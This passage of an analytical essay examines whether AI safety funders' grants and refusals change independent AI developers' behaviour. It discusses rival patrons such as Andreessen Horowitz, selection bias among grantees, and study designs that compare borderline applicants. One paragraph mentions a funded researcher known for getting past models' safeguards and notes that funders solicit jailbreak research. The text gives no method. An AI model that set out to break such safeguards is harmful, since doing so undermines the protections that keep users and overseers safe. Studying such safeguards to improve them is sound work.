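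A wealthy firm that doesn't need safety researchers' approval can give money, contacts and praise to a developer those researchers call reckless. Such support may make it easier for the developer to stop caring what the safety community thinks. These patrons resemble the aggressive advisers who appealed to dismissive taxpayers in Braithwaite's surveys.

But a tax adviser helps clients deal with a law that applies to them, and no such law applied to Hartford. Taxpayers also hire their advisers, whereas Andreessen Horowitz chooses whom to pay and has its own aims. It invests in AI and lobbied against SB 1047, so it is closer to a rival authority than to a hired expert. Hartford also took his position before he found his patron, while the order of events is less clear for Braithwaite's taxpayers.

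Most recipients of grants from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) don't seem to be defying anyone. The second batch, announced in *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants*, went mainly to tools for training, running and testing language models, and to AI image projects. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced a third batch to support work "outside of the major labs". Its recipients included the makers of SWE-Bench and ARC Prize, two respected tests of AI ability.

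That batch also included Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher known for getting past models' safeguards. Open Philanthropy had invited applications for research on the same skill a few months earlier, so people who are good at breaking safeguards may be able to choose between funders. Open Philanthropy wanted the results to improve safeguards, while the venture capital firm wrote of pushing "the limit of what's possible with AI". A developer's choice might depend on how each funder has treated them, but nobody has studied this.

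Smaller patrons give money with even fewer conditions. AI Grant offers $5,000 to $50,000 for open-source projects "no strings attached", and has supported work on GGUF, a file format that people use to run models at home. The more such patrons there are, the less a safety funder can delay development by withholding money.

### Developers whom safety funders refused

Apart from EleutherAI, there are hardly any public cases of a safety funder refusing an independent developer, and none with clear dates for both the refusal and what the developer did next. Funders keep refusals confidential, and unsuccessful applicants have little reason to publicize them. A developer who released something out of spite after a refusal might not mention the refusal either.

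According to the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, many of the refused projects in *Select examples of adverse selection* later got money from other funders or private donors. Some of the donors the managers talked to had given money because they were confident that the fund would, not knowing that it had already refused. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse among funders. The later funding also means that many of the refused applicants carried on with their plans, whatever they thought of the fund.

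Another manager suspected that some people the fund couldn't afford to support would take jobs at the large AI companies. The manager knew of people interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a secure job near safety work and nothing else was available. If this is common, refusing to fund promising researchers may speed up AI development without making anyone defiant.

The fund turned down about 600 applications in the year to March 2023. If one refusal in 16 had led to a provocation, as in the invented example of a programmer rejected by a funder, there would have been nearly 40 from that year alone. No such release is publicly known. Refusals may still sometimes provoke people, since most of the applicants were probably not developers and a few provocations could have gone unnoticed, but this suggests that it happens much less often than one time in 16.

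### Why grantees' cooperation proves little

A funder's grantees may be careful only because it chose careful people.

Suppose 100 developers apply for grants, and half of them would consult safety researchers before a release whether or not they got one. The funder is good at recognising these developers and gives them 27 of its 30 grants. Ninety per cent of its grantees then consult researchers, compared with 33 per cent of the developers it refused. The grants have changed nobody's behaviour, even though this difference makes them look very effective.

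Safety funders probably select people this way. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a field with a strong shared culture and close ties to its major donors. Critics have called it a "near-monoculture". A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund didn't return to the job partly because of doubts about a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles". Some selection also happens before anyone applies, because a developer who despises the safety community is unlikely to ask it for money. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving complains that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see.

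Funders don't always select people who already agree with them. One frequent critic of Open Philanthropy accepted that its staff would work with its strong critics, but thought its main donors were less willing. Grants to such critics would be the most informative, because a change in their stance would be harder to explain by their earlier beliefs.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

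A funder could avoid much of this problem by comparing applicants who only just got a grant with those who only just missed one. Suppose it scores applications out of 100 and funds those that score at least 70. Applicants who scored 95 and 30 probably differ in many ways, but those who scored 71 and 69 are very similar and could easily have swapped places if someone else had read their applications. If applicants just above and just below 70 behave differently a year later, the funder's decision is the most likely reason.

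For example, 80 per cent of all grantees might consult safety researchers before a release, compared with 40 per cent of all rejected applicants. If the figures were 61 per cent for applicants who narrowly won funding and 55 per cent for those who narrowly missed it, the funding decision would account for only about 6 percentage points of the 40-point gap, at least for borderline applicants.

The funder would have to measure everyone's posture before announcing its decisions, because a later gap between the groups could come from winners becoming more committed, losers becoming less committed, or both. If both groups started with an average commitment of 3.5 on Braithwaite's five-point scale, and a year later the winners averaged 3.7 and the losers 3.3, the grants would seem to have raised commitment by as much as the refusals lowered it. A survey taken only at the end would show the gap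 of 0.4 but not how much each group had changed. It would also help to survey similar developers who never applied, in case everyone's opinions had shifted during the year.

The comparison would need many applicants. With 40 on each side of the line, the gap would have to be over 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. A good chance of detecting a 6-point gap would require about 1,000 on each side, so several funders would have to pool many years of applications. If half of the near-misses found money elsewhere, the comparison would also show only about half of the funding's effect. A manager who raised a friend's score from 69 to 70 would bias the comparison.

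Funders already have some of the records needed to compare borderline applicants. Lightcone Commons asks its evaluators to rank projects, but it may have no single funding cutoff because its donors follow different evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund once published a list of nine disguised projects, asking for between $6,000 and $175,000, that it had narrowly accepted or refused. It didn't say which it had accepted, but its managers must have known. None of the nine was a plan to publish a general-purpose model. The developers who worry the safety community most may be far from the cutoff, or may never apply, in which case the comparison would reveal little about them.

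A funder could more easily study how the manner of a refusal affects applicants by copying the Australian tax office's experiment with letters. It could send half of its unsuccessful applicants, chosen at random, the usual template, and the rest a few sentences of reasons and the name of someone to write to. A year later it could ask both groups what they had built, what they had released and whether they would apply again. The experiment would include applicants refused by a wide margin, and the funder wouldn't have to fund anyone it thought dangerous.
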